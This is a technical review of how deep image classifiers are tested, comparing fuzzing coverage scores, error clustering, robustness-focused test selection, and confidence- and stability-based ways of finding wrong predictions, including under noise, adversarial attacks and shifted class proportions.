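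For datasets with ten classes, Gupta and colleagues used 100 confidence bins and a cap of ten inputs per cell, which would allow 10,000 inputs. The ten bins below the minimum confidence of 0.1 stay empty, so the maximum is 9,000. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they used ten bins with the same cap.

The experiments compared CoDoFuzz with ten other coverage scores on six datasets. Each run started from 1,000 correctly classified images, altered them by cropping, rotating, blurring and similar changes, and stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours. Each experiment ran five times with different seeds, and within each repeat every method used the same seeds and kinds of alteration.

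The table gives the averages over the five repeats. "Best other" is the highest result among the ten other methods, which does not always come from the same method. An error type is a pair of a true class and a wrong predicted class, such as a ship classified as a truck.

| Dataset | Errors: CoDoFuzz | Errors: best other | Average entropy: CoDoFuzz | Average entropy: best other | Error types: CoDoFuzz | Error types: best other |
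|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,487 | 842 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 57 | 50 |
| FashionMNIST | 2,384 | 2,227 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 55 | 51 |
| SVHN | 2,425 | 1,992 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 72 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,496 | 1,756 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 83 | 84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,704 | 2,762 | 1.55 | 0.97 | 1,059 | 891 |
| ImageNet | 5,206 | 3,143 | 1.46 | 0.99 | 1,660 | 1,119 |

CoDoFuzz found the most errors on all six datasets. Clustering-based coverage, which keeps an input if it produces a pattern of activations unlike those seen before, came second on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CoDoFuzz also found the most error types on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where it found 740 more errors than clustering-based coverage but 83 types rather than 84. With ten classes there are only 90 possible types, so both methods found nearly all of them.

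The grid largely guarantees high entropy, which makes the entropy results less informative. Once the top bin holds ten "cat" predictions, the fuzzer accepts only "cat" predictions with lower confidence. Suppose a suite filled the bins between 0.5 and 1 evenly. For a given confidence in this range, entropy is lowest when all the remaining probability goes to one other class. Averaging that minimum over the range gives 0.5 with natural logarithms, so the suite's average entropy would be at least 0.5 for any network. Filling the bins below 0.5 as well would raise the average. The high entropy shows that CoDoFuzz filled its grid, but it is not evidence that the network's predictions are unusually uncertain.

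The cap may also make CoDoFuzz discard many confident errors, which a confidence threshold can't catch. CoDoFuzz doesn't use labels to select what it keeps, so a wrong "cat" prediction with confidence 0.995 counts toward the same limit of ten as all the correct ones.

### More errors but little extra accuracy

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the suites improve the network. They added each suite to the original training data, retrained the network, and measured its accuracy on up to 10,000 images made by random fuzzing. They did this for CoDoFuzz, clustering-based coverage and NLC, a score based on the spread of each layer's outputs.

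| Dataset | Accuracy before retraining | After NLC suite | After clustering-based suite | After CoDoFuzz suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.16% | 97.06% | 98.32% | 98.45% |
| FashionMNIST | 77.64% | 82.03% | 84.50% | 85.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.71% | 93.27% | 93.76% | 93.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.58% | 83.56% | 84.12% | 84.26% |

On CIFAR-10, CoDoFuzz found 42% more errors than clustering-based coverage, but the retrained network was 0.06 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, it found 34% more errors and the retrained network was 0.14 points more accurate. Both accuracy differences are much smaller than the standard deviation between repeats, which was about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and at least 1 point on CIFAR-100.

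Errors and improvement may still be related. NLC found the fewest errors of the three on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, and its suites helped least. But on MNIST it found slightly more errors than clustering-based coverage, 477 against 459, and the network retrained on its suite was 1.26 points less accurate. Perhaps the first thousand or so errors provide most of the improvement a network can get from this kind of suite, and further errors add little.

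It is also unclear how much the errors contributed. The suites also contain correctly classified images, and training on altered images often helps whether or not the network misclassified them. The experiment did not include a network retrained on the same number of randomly altered images, which would have been a useful comparison.

The accuracy figures measure average performance under random crops, rotations and blurs, not performance on clean images or against an attacker. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy before retraining is higher than the clean accuracy of 77.56%, probably because the random fuzzing also started from images that the network already classified correctly.

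### What the number of errors depends on

An error count can measure robustness if the inputs are fixed in advance. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues rotated whole test sets of images by up to 5, 10 or 15 degrees, and the number of errors rose with the angle. These counts measure robustness to rotation, which is a form of corruption robustness.

In fuzzing, the number of errors found depends heavily on the fuzzer. On the same MNIST network, fuzzing guided by ordinary neuron coverage found an average of one error, while CoDoFuzz found 1,487. The network has only 236 neurons. Once the suite has activated every neuron that the altered images can activate, no new image raises the coverage score, so the fuzzer stops accepting images. The low error count results from this limit, not from the network's robustness.

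The number of failures found also depends on the allowed alterations and the search budget. Vekariya and colleagues collected 923,289 failures for a CIFAR-100 network with a clean accuracy of 74%, while CoDoFuzz found 3,704 for one with 77.56%. Even if the first total combines all 21 of their fuzzing set-ups for that dataset, it averages about 44,000 failures per set-up, roughly 12 times CoDoFuzz's total. The difference in accuracy can't explain this gap. Vekariya and colleagues started from 7,400 seeds instead of 1,000 and allowed weather effects and other large changes to the image.

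A fuzzer can also produce many failures from the same few seeds. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of seeds that led to at least one failure under three rules for choosing which image to alter next. TensorFuzz, an early fuzzer that mostly returns to recently altered images, produced failures from 7% of the seeds on average. DeepHunter's rule, which makes an image less likely to be chosen the more often the fuzzer has altered it, reached 65%. Their own rule, which limits how often the fuzzer can return to any one seed, reached 78%.

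Error counts can mislead when comparing networks because a fuzzer may find many failing copies of the same seed. Suppose it starts from the same 1,000 seeds for two networks, C and D. For C, it finds 40 failing copies of each of 50 seeds, or 2,000 errors. For D, it finds two failing copies of each of 500 seeds, or 1,000 errors. C has twice as many errors, but the fuzzer found none for 95% of its seeds, compared with 50% for D. Adversarial accuracy avoids this problem because it counts each image once, however many perturbations cause an error.

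A test suite built for one network can't rank several networks. Vekariya and colleagues report that their original networks had an average accuracy of 2.82% on the images the fuzzer stored as failures. This figure is almost no evidence of robustness, because the fuzzer stored an image only when the network got it wrong. Another network might do much better on the same images simply because the fuzzer hadn't chosen them to fool it. A fair comparison needs either a fixed set of altered images, as in ImageNet-C, or a separate search for each network with the same seeds, alterations and budget.

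The same selection inflates the apparent benefit of retraining. Accuracy on failures that the networks had not trained on rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, but the selection had made the starting accuracy very low. The failures used for retraining and evaluation were also altered copies of the same test images, so the retrained networks were not evaluated on unfamiliar images.

### Grouping errors into faults

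Many errors can share a single cause, so the number of errors a test suite finds is not the number of faults. In ordinary software, a tester can trace failures to faulty lines of code and count those faults instead. Neural networks have no such lines, so *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif et al., 2023) estimates the number of faults by grouping similar errors.

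They first collect every training and test image that the network misclassifies. A separate network, VGG-16, turns each image into 512 numbers describing features such as shapes and colours, and they add the true and predicted classes. They then reduce the number of dimensions and use an algorithm to find dense clusters. They count each cluster as one fault and discard errors that belong to no cluster.

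In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, Aghababaeyan (2024) estimates the number of faults in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 by clustering the images they misclassified. ResNet20 misclassified 3,575 training and test images, which formed 177 clusters, and a 12-layer network misclassified 2,880, which formed 187. ResNet20 made 24% more errors but had slightly fewer estimated faults. The difference in clusters is too small to mean much, since their number depends on the algorithm's settings.

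To check that the clusters correspond to real causes, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained each network on its original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They did this five times for each of the network's ten largest clusters. ResNet20 had originally misclassified all these images. After retraining, it correctly classified 69% of the held-out images from the same cluster and 29.8% of the images in other clusters. For the 12-layer network, the figures were 66.6% and 27.7%.

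The gap of almost 40 percentage points is good evidence that errors in the same cluster have something in common. The improvement on other clusters could mean that some clusters share a cause, but it could also come from retraining itself, which changes a network's predictions on borderline images even without new data. Aghababaeyan and colleagues do not report how many errors disappear when they retrain on the original data alone. They also tested only the largest clusters, so the smaller ones may be less coherent.

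They then tested which properties of a test set correlate with finding more faults. They drew random sets of 100 to 1,000 images and compared seven coverage scores with the number of faults in each set. Only 18 of the 210 combinations of score, network, dataset and set size showed a significant positive correlation, and about five would be expected by chance.

Geometric diversity did much better, with a significant positive correlation in all 30 combinations that Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried. This score measures the volume spanned by the images' features, so it is high when the images differ in many ways. The comparison somewhat favours diversity, because VGG-16 supplies the features for both the diversity score and the fault clusters. The researchers partly address this concern by clustering all the test images, including those classified correctly. Sets that covered more of these clusters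 did not contain significantly more faults.

### Choosing tests that improve robustness

In *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that testers want inputs that the network misclassifies, and should look for them directly instead of trying to make test sets diverse. The six scores they designed for this purpose were better at revealing errors than diversity scores in every setting they tested. Diversity scores were especially weak at identifying errors caused by small perturbations.

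Their position conflicts with that of Aghababaeyan and colleagues mainly because the goals differ. If a car's vision system misreads a stop sign under light blur, one confirmed example may be enough to delay the system's release, whether or not a hundred similar examples exist. But a team that wants to know what to fix needs examples of different problems. The errors are useful in both cases, but their number does not measure how robust the network is.

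Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, take a more direct approach and judge a test by how much it improves robustness when the network trains on it. Their method uses the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. They estimate how much further the loss could rise if the image changed by a small distance ε:

first-order loss = ε × ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the image‖

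The gradient is large where the loss changes quickly. For an image that already fools the network, a gradient near zero usually means that the attack has reached a local peak in the loss, so small further changes to the image would hardly increase it. One version of RobOT selects the tests with the smallest and largest gradients, and another samples evenly across the whole range of gradient sizes.

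RobOT's selections were compared with those of DeepGini, which favours images for which the network spreads its probabilities most evenly across the classes. Each method selected between 1% and 10% of the images in each of four large collections of generated images for retraining. RobOT's selections improved robustness more in all but one case, and their average improvement was 30% to 85% larger, depending on the collection.

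Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to DeepGini's tendency to select tests with a low loss. Suppose a network gives one image's correct class a probability of 0.45 and a wrong class 0.5. The network is unsure, and the usual logarithmic loss is only 0.8. For a second image, it gives the correct class 0.01 and a wrong class 0.98, so it is confident and the loss is 4.6. Selecting by uncertainty favors the first image, although the second is the worse mistake. Tests with low-confidence predictions are therefore not necessarily the best for improving robustness.

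They also compared their fuzzer with ADAPT, which tries to increase neuron coverage. After both had run for 20 minutes, the averages over four datasets were:

| Fuzzer | Generated tests | Robustness improvement after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RobOT | 13,667 | 51.1% |
| ADAPT | 17,864 | 34.2% |

RobOT's fuzzer produced fewer tests but a larger improvement on every dataset. All the tests in this comparison were images that changed the network's prediction, so the result is direct evidence that more failures need not lead to a more robust network.

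The size of the advantage is less certain. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on images made with two standard attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. This probably favours a method that selects tests by the same gradient. When they trained networks on images from these attacks and tested them on failures from three other testing tools, accuracy was about 19 to 26% lower. If they made the evaluation images only once, against the original network, the results would also overstate robustness, because an attacker could search for new weaknesses after retraining.

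### Estimating robustness to combined perturbations

Another option is to estimate accuracy under conditions chosen in advance instead of searching for failures. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) does this for combinations of perturbations, such as low blur with high brightness and medium zoom. The robustness score for each combination is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly after all the changes. The score is an ordinary estimate of accuracy because TestifAI doesn't pick out inputs that the network misclassifies. Each score also applies to an exactly specified set of changes.

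Testing every combination of perturbations is difficult because there are so many. Three perturbations at six levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations, and testing them all on 10,000 images takes 2.16 million passes through the network. TestifAI runs only the 91 combinations that involve at most two perturbations. It then trains a random forest, a simple model made of many decision trees, on those results to predict the results for the other 125.

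TestifAI tests pairs of perturbations because one can make another more or less harmful. If perturbations acted independently, multiplying the accuracies under each one would give the accuracy under all of them. For example, a network that makes no errors on the original images and stays correct on 90% of them after zooming, 80% after a contrast change and 70% after blurring would classify 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, correctly after all three. To save time, TestifAI runs each test on batches of 100 inputs and stops when the score settles.

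Arif and colleagues tested TestifAI on four image tasks and one task of judging whether two questions have the same meaning. It needed roughly 60 to 80% fewer passes than testing every combination, and they reported an overall error below 7% for its estimates. The estimates were less accurate for the harshest conditions. When all three perturbations were at level 3 or above, the error in average accuracy reached 0.109 on one task. TestifAI had run none of these combinations, which may matter most for safety.

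An average over all 216 combinations also gives each one equal weight. A camera may only rarely face strong blur and extreme brightness together, so the average could be much lower than the accuracy the operator sees in practice. TestifAI lets users query a particular region instead, such as all combinations with zoom above level 2. The user still has to decide which conditions are realistic and when an altered image becomes unrecognisable.

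The method works only for perturbations that users can divide into a few levels of severity. It doesn't apply to attacks that use the network's gradients to design a separate change for each input, so a high TestifAI score is not evidence of high adversarial accuracy.

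## Experiments on whether low confidence finds wrong predictions

A fuzzer can reuse the label of the image it altered, but images collected from a system in use have no labels until someone adds them. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2019) note in *DeepGini* that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. A team that can label only a few hundred new images wants to choose as many as possible that the model misclassifies. Testers therefore often sort the images by the model's confidence and label those with the lowest confidence first. This works if the model is wrong more often when its confidence is low, which is a separate question from whether a perturbation would change a prediction.

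### DeepGini

Feng and colleagues sort images by a score that uses all the class probabilities:

DeepGini(x) = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²)

The score is the chance that two classes drawn at random from the model's output probabilities would differ. For an image with the probabilities (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the squares add up to 0.38, so the score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. For one with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), they add up to 0.66, so the score is 0.34. A tester would label the first image before the second because its score is higher.

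With two classes, DeepGini, entropy and confidence always rank images in the same order, because all three depend only on the larger probability. With more classes, they can disagree. An image with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) has lower confidence than one with (0.55, 0.225, 0.225), but their DeepGini scores are 0.50 and 0.60, so DeepGini ranks the second image as more uncertain.

To judge an order, Feng and colleagues used the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). It is the area under a curve that plots the share of errors found against the share of images labelled. If k of the n images are errors and they come at positions o₁, …, o_k, then

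APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k)/(kn) + 1/(2n)

Suppose a model misclassifies two of ten images, and a ranking puts them first and third. The APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. A random order averages 0.5. The best order here scores 0.9 and the worst 0.1. Feng and colleagues therefore rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1, which turns 0.85 into 0.94.

On the 10,000 MNIST test images, DeepGini scored 0.984 and took less than half a second. The best ordering based on neuron coverage or similar measures scored 0.658. Feng and colleagues also sorted a collection of adversarial images with each method and retrained eight networks on the first 10%. Networks retrained on DeepGini's selection correctly classified an average of 96% of other adversarial images, compared with 83 to 85% for the coverage-based selections.

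These results made DeepGini a standard method, but the methods it was compared with were weak. Some of the coverage-based orders were worse than random, and the retraining comparison did not include a randomly selected set. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption can fail, since a network may give a wrong class a clearly higher probability than the right one.

### Simpler scores do as well

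In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the study with 32,200 trained models and added several simpler scores. They also replaced the adversarial images with corrupted inputs, such as blurred images and text with typing errors, because they thought the adversarial images had favoured DeepGini. Many attacks make the smallest change that flips the prediction, so the right class keeps a high probability and the output looks uncertain.

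The table gives their APFD values in percent, first for the unaltered test set and then for a larger set that also contains corrupted inputs. IMDB is a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Distance-based surprise measures how unusual the network's internal response to an input is compared with its responses to the training data.

| Test data | Confidence | DeepGini | Entropy | Distance-based surprise |
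|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2 / 88.1 | 98.2 / 87.8 | 98.2 / 87.3 | 92.5 / 69.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 86.4 / 72.3 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 86.0 / 72.5 | 76.7 / 71.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 71.0 / 69.0 | 61.2 / 57.9 |
| IMDB | 73.5 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |

Confidence, DeepGini and entropy performed almost equally on every test set. On IMDB this was inevitable because there are only two classes. Distance-based surprise did worse than all three on every test set and took more than 17 minutes to sort the MNIST images.

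The lower values for the corrupted sets are harder to interpret. Without rescaling, the highest possible APFD is one minus half the error rate, so a set with more errors has a lower maximum. If Weiss and Tonella did not rescale, part of the drop is due to the higher error rate rather than a worse order.

Low confidence was less clearly useful for choosing training data. On corrupted film reviews, two surprise measures selected clearly better retraining data than DeepGini. Weiss and Tonella note that choosing training data has a different aim from finding wrong predictions, because the most useful new training examples are those unlike the existing ones, whether or not the model misclassifies them.

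Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed ranking predictions by the largest softmax probability as a baseline that better methods should beat. Besides the CIFAR-10 result described earlier, they measured an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.82 on film reviews. For labelling words by part of speech, it was 0.96 on newspaper text and 0.89 on tweets.

Many low-confidence predictions can be correct even when the AUROC is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of predictions flagged for low confidence that are errors, averaged over thresholds. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.43, far above the 0.05 expected by chance but low enough that many of the flagged predictions were correct.

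Later methods have not consistently beaten the baseline. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) concludes that none of the prevalent methods outperformed it across a range of realistic causes of failure. The paper also notes that rounding can make the baseline look worse than it is. With 32-bit numbers, two-class predictions with logit margins of 20 and 30 both get a confidence of exactly 1, so they can't be ranked by confidence. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no advanced score that consistently beat the baseline on medical images. A score's success at calibration or at spotting unfamiliar data did not reliably predict how well it detected errors.

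*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested three scores for finding the errors of a network that classified 92.92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Confidence and entropy each had an AUROC of 0.923. The third score, the distance between an image's internal features and the average for its predicted class, had an AUROC of 0.822. Combining all three gave 0.881, which is worse than confidence or entropy alone. One possible reason is that the combining method fits error probabilities and does not directly optimise the ranking. The experiment used a single network, and other distance measures might do better.

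Gogulapati also chose thresholds for accepting predictions, using 1,000 labelled images and a target error rate of at most 5%. With a threshold on entropy, the system accepted 84.82% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The 1,518 images it rejected therefore contained about 534 of the network's 708 errors. A person checking the rejected images would catch about three quarters of the errors, but nearly two thirds of the images they checked would have correct predictions.

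### Inputs that defeat the assumption

The rankings above work on ordinary test data because confident wrong predictions and uncertain correct ones are in the minority. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced both kinds to see how they affected eight selection methods. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a population of images, keeps the ones closest to a goal and recombines them. The algorithm changed the images' contrast and brightness and added blur and noise, with a limit on how much any pixel could change.

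On CIFAR-10, a prediction counted as right but unsure if it was correct, its confidence was at most 0.5, and the top two probabilities differed by at most 0.01. It counted as wrong but certain if it was incorrect and its confidence was above 0.95. For CIFAR-100, where confidence is usually spread over more classes, the confidence limits were 0.1 and 0.5, respectively.

Each method could select 10% of the original number of test images for labelling, and Hu and colleagues added the same number of generated images to the test set. They scored each method by dividing the number of misclassified images it selected by the largest number it could have selected. On the original data, selecting the images with the lowest-confidence predictions scored an average of 0.70 across ten networks, compared with 0.14 for random selection.

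Adding images that the network classified correctly but with low confidence lowered the score for selection by confidence to 0.09, below the 0.13 for random selection. DeepGini's score fell from 0.69 to 0.14. The experiment's design made this outcome almost inevitable, because the network was about as uncertain as it could be about the added images, and there were enough of them to use up the whole labelling budget. The result proves that a network can classify many images correctly when its top classes are nearly tied, but not that such images are common in practice.

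When images misclassified with high confidence were added, the score for selection by confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Most of this drop occurs because the score divides the number of errors found by the largest number a method could select, which the added images increased. One MNIST network misclassified 193 of the original 10,000 images, and its score of 0.92 means that selection by confidence found about 178 of them. With 1,000 confident errors added, the largest number a method could select rose to 1,000 and the score fell to 0.18, which still means about 180 errors found. Selection by confidence found practically none of the added errors on any of the ten networks.

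Missing confident errors matters more than the change in score. If a network starts making them, a tester who labels only low-confidence images will see about as many errors as before and may conclude that nothing has changed. A small random sample would reveal the problem, because random selection found about 9% of the added errors by labeling roughly 10% of the images.

Hu and colleagues then retrained the networks on the selected images. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.69 percentage points with the original data and 1.49 points with the addition of images misclassified with high confidence. With the addition of images classified correctly but with low confidence, accuracy fell by 0.33 points, and 55 of the 80 retrained networks became less accurate. However, the test data for this comparison also included generated images. By design, the original network had classified all the added low-confidence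 images correctly, so retraining could not improve accuracy on them.

The methods least affected by images that the network classified correctly but with low confidence did not rely on uncertainty alone. The score of PRIMA, which alters both the inputs and the network and looks for changed predictions, fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Hu and colleagues suggest that PRIMA was less affected because an image close to the boundary may still keep its class when altered. PRIMA found 7% of confident errors, slightly fewer than random selection.

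### Confidence against stability

PRIMA's results raise the question of whether checking a prediction's stability adds anything to confidence. Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations to find out. They perturbed each image in six mild ways: a rotation of two degrees, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is

consistency = ½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − average change in confidence)

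If five of the six perturbations leave an image's predicted class unchanged and its confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is ½ × 0.833 + ½ × 0.94, or 0.89.

The evaluations covered five groups of models, mostly with three repeats of each combination of model and dataset. "Frozen" networks keep their ImageNet weights except in the last layer, which is trained for the new task. Transformers are a different type of network from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones on unmodified images.

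| Models | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| A mixed set of 13 architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Sets of five last layers on one network | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

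Confidence was better than the consistency score at finding wrong predictions in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.073. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh tried other ways of measuring the change in confidence and other weights for the two halves of the score, but confidence still did better.

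Label stability was worse than the logit margin at finding confident errors, which a confidence threshold would miss. In each run, about 600 images had a confidence of at least 0.9, and about 15 of those predictions were wrong. Among these images, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, barely above chance, while the logit margin, computed from the original output, had an AUROC of 0.773.

This fits the redundancy condition described earlier, under which a stability check adds nothing if perturbations change the logits of right and wrong predictions similarly. Kalita and Singh grouped images with similar logit margins and tested whether the size of the logit change distinguished right from wrong predictions within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, close to the chance level of 0.5. Mild perturbations change the logits of right and wrong predictions by about the same amount, and the predictions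 that flip are mostly those that started with a small margin.

This agrees with the view that low-confidence predictions are easier to flip, at least under these six perturbations. But the rank correlation between logit margin and label stability averaged only 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The size of a perturbation was also a poor predictor of its effect. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the images less than the increase in brightness did, but it flipped 21.7% of the frozen convolutional networks' predictions, while the brightness increase flipped 2.8%.

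Kalita and Singh also tested the guarantee described earlier, in which an image passes if its logit margin exceeds a threshold set on calibration images. With a tolerance of 5%, at most 0.3% of images in any run passed and then flipped. Predictions were correct for 98.9% of the images that passed and 82.6% of the others. However, the test is very cautious, and only 1.2% of images passed for frozen convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

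Perturbed copies were more useful for averaging than for measuring disagreement. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh averaged the class probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image. Confidence computed from these averages had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. Averaging made no difference in the mixed set of 13 architectures.

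Detavernier and De Bock had more success combining two kinds of score, perhaps because their robustness measure perturbs the model instead of the input. On one solar flare dataset, the average accuracy over all rejection rates was 0.860 when they ranked predictions by entropy, 0.869 with the robustness measure and 0.884 with both.

### Noise

Kalita and Singh took the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Over all corruptions, confidence was still slightly ahead of the consistency score, at 0.835 against 0.828. On the four kinds of noise, however, the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

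Under noise, the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring was probably caused by the noise, while one based on the object is more likely to stay the same. The score computed from blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

The benefit of adding stability is hard to get without knowing what kind of corruption to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a simple model to predict errors from confidence and stability. Adding stability raised the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when the model was trained on labelled examples of the same corruption, by 0.067 when it was trained on other kinds of noise, and by less than 0.01 when it was trained on only clean images or on every kind of corruption except noise. On blurred images, adding stability worsened the performance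 of a model trained on the other kinds of corruption.

Raising the strength of all six perturbations from the first level to the fifth reduced the consistency score's AUROC on clean images from 0.903 to 0.755. At the fifth level, the perturbations were probably flipping many correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

A model's average stability was also a poor predictor of its corruption robustness. Ranking the 13 architectures by clean accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy on corrupted images (rank correlation 0.99). Once Kalita and Singh accounted for clean accuracy, the average consistency score did not help predict corruption robustness. Confidence also gave better estimates of accuracy on whole corrupted datasets than consistency did.

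### Attacks

The reversal was much larger under attack. Kalita and Singh attacked the images with projected gradient descent, which changes an image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss. They then measured how well each score separated attacked images from clean ones, treating low confidence or low consistency as the sign of an attack.

| Largest change to each colour value | Confidence | Consistency score | Change in internal features |
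|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | 0.370 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| 4 steps | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| 8 steps | 0.023 | 0.726 | 0.888 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones. The attack continues after the class flips and pushes the wrong class far ahead, so a count of low-confidence predictions would fall while the network's accuracy collapsed. The attacks that worried Weiss and Tonella have the opposite effect because they stop just across the boundary. A network's uncertainty about attacked images therefore depends on the attacker's method as well as the network.

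Flagging very high confidence as suspicious would catch most of the images in the last row. But this check would flag many ordinary, correct predictions too, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping earlier.

The consistency score did better, as Kalita and Singh had expected, because mild perturbations can disrupt the attack. It also ranked errors better when clean and attacked images were mixed, with an AUROC of 0.87 at the smallest attack size, against 0.32 for confidence. The measure in the table's last column, how far the perturbations move the features just before the network's final layer, did better still. This movement is therefore a more sensitive sign of an attack than whether the label flips.

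An attacker who knows about the check can work around it. Kalita and Singh gave the attack a second goal of keeping the new prediction stable under the six perturbations. With a limit of 4 steps, the original attack changed 98% of predictions, and the consistency score detected attacked images with an AUROC of 0.81. Weighting the second goal heavily lowered the AUROC to 0.09, but only 6% of attacks succeeded.

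Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker can rarely fool the model and stay stable at the same time, but with a smaller weight, the attack succeeded on 70% of images and the AUROC for detection fell to 0.67. With a limit of 8 steps, it succeeded on 86% with the same AUROC. They did not try stronger versions of this attack, which might do better on both goals.

### Unsure but stable

Two of Kalita and Singh's cases show how much confidence, accuracy and stability can diverge without any attack. In the first, they trained new last layers on the features of a CIFAR-10 network and stopped training one of them after only 50 steps.

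| Last layer | Accuracy | Average confidence | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 92.1% | 0.963 | 94.3% |
| Trained for 50 steps | 79.3% | 0.255 | 90.9% |
| Half the features switched off at random | 86.7% | 0.892 | 81.9% |

The briefly trained layer had an error rate of 21%, although its average confidence was only 0.255. With ten classes, confidence can't fall below 0.1, so an average of 0.255 means that at most 19% of its predictions could have had a confidence of 0.9 or more. At a threshold of 0.9, at least 81% of its predictions would therefore count as low-confidence, and most of its predictions would be both correct and low-confidence.

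They were also nearly as stable as those of the fully trained layer. This is probably because a few training steps leave the last layer with small weights and therefore small logits, much as a high temperature would. The margins are small, but the perturbations also change the logits very little. Accuracy was also lower, so the difference is not purely one of scale, as it would be with temperature.

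For the third layer in the table, Kalita and Singh left dropout on during testing, which switches off a random half of the features each time the network makes a prediction. This layer's confidence was more than three times that of the briefly trained layer, but its predictions were less stable. Some of that instability comes from the random switching and would appear even if the image stayed the same.

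A count of low-confidence predictions would rank the briefly trained layer as by far the worst of the three. Its consistency score of 0.945 was close to the fully trained layer's 0.955, so that score would not reveal a problem. Only comparing accuracy with confidence shows that the layer is severely underconfident.

### Stable but wrong

In the second case, many predictions were stable but wrong. Kalita and Singh trained four frozen convolutional networks to classify retinal scans as normal or as showing one of three kinds of disease. The networks had accuracies between 62% and 65%, but 91% to 93% of their labels were stable. Since 35% to 38% of the predictions were wrong, most of the wrong ones must have stayed the same under most of the perturbations.

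When Kalita and Singh trained a network from scratch on retinal scans alone, its accuracy was 75.3% and its label stability 95.3%, so it still made far more errors than its stability would suggest. The same mismatch in the other networks, which had learned their features from everyday photographs, may therefore not be due to poor features.

The change in class proportions is part of the explanation. In the training data, 47.2% of scans were normal and only 8.0% showed drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. The test set had equal numbers of all four classes. One of the frozen networks correctly classified only 12% of the test scans with drusen.

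A network can learn the training data well and still make this kind of error. Suppose a scan's features are three times as common in eyes with drusen as in normal eyes. The training set had 5.9 times as many normal scans as drusen scans, so "normal" is still about twice as probable as "drusen", and the network should choose it. In the test set, where the two classes are equally common, "drusen" would be three times as probable as "normal". Slight blur does not change the preference for "normal" that the network learned from the training proportions, so the wrong answer can be very stable.

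If the new proportions are known, one can correct for them by adding a number to each logit:

corrected logit = logit + log(share of the class in the test data / share in the training data)

For the retinal scans, this correction adds 1.14 to the logit for drusen and subtracts 0.64 from the logit for normal. Averaged over 33 runs with different kinds of training, it raised the share of drusen scans that the networks recognised from 14% to 53%. It also reduced the gap between the average consistency score and accuracy from 0.264 to 0.162. When Kalita and Singh estimated the new proportions from unlabelled scans instead, the gap fell only to 0.224.

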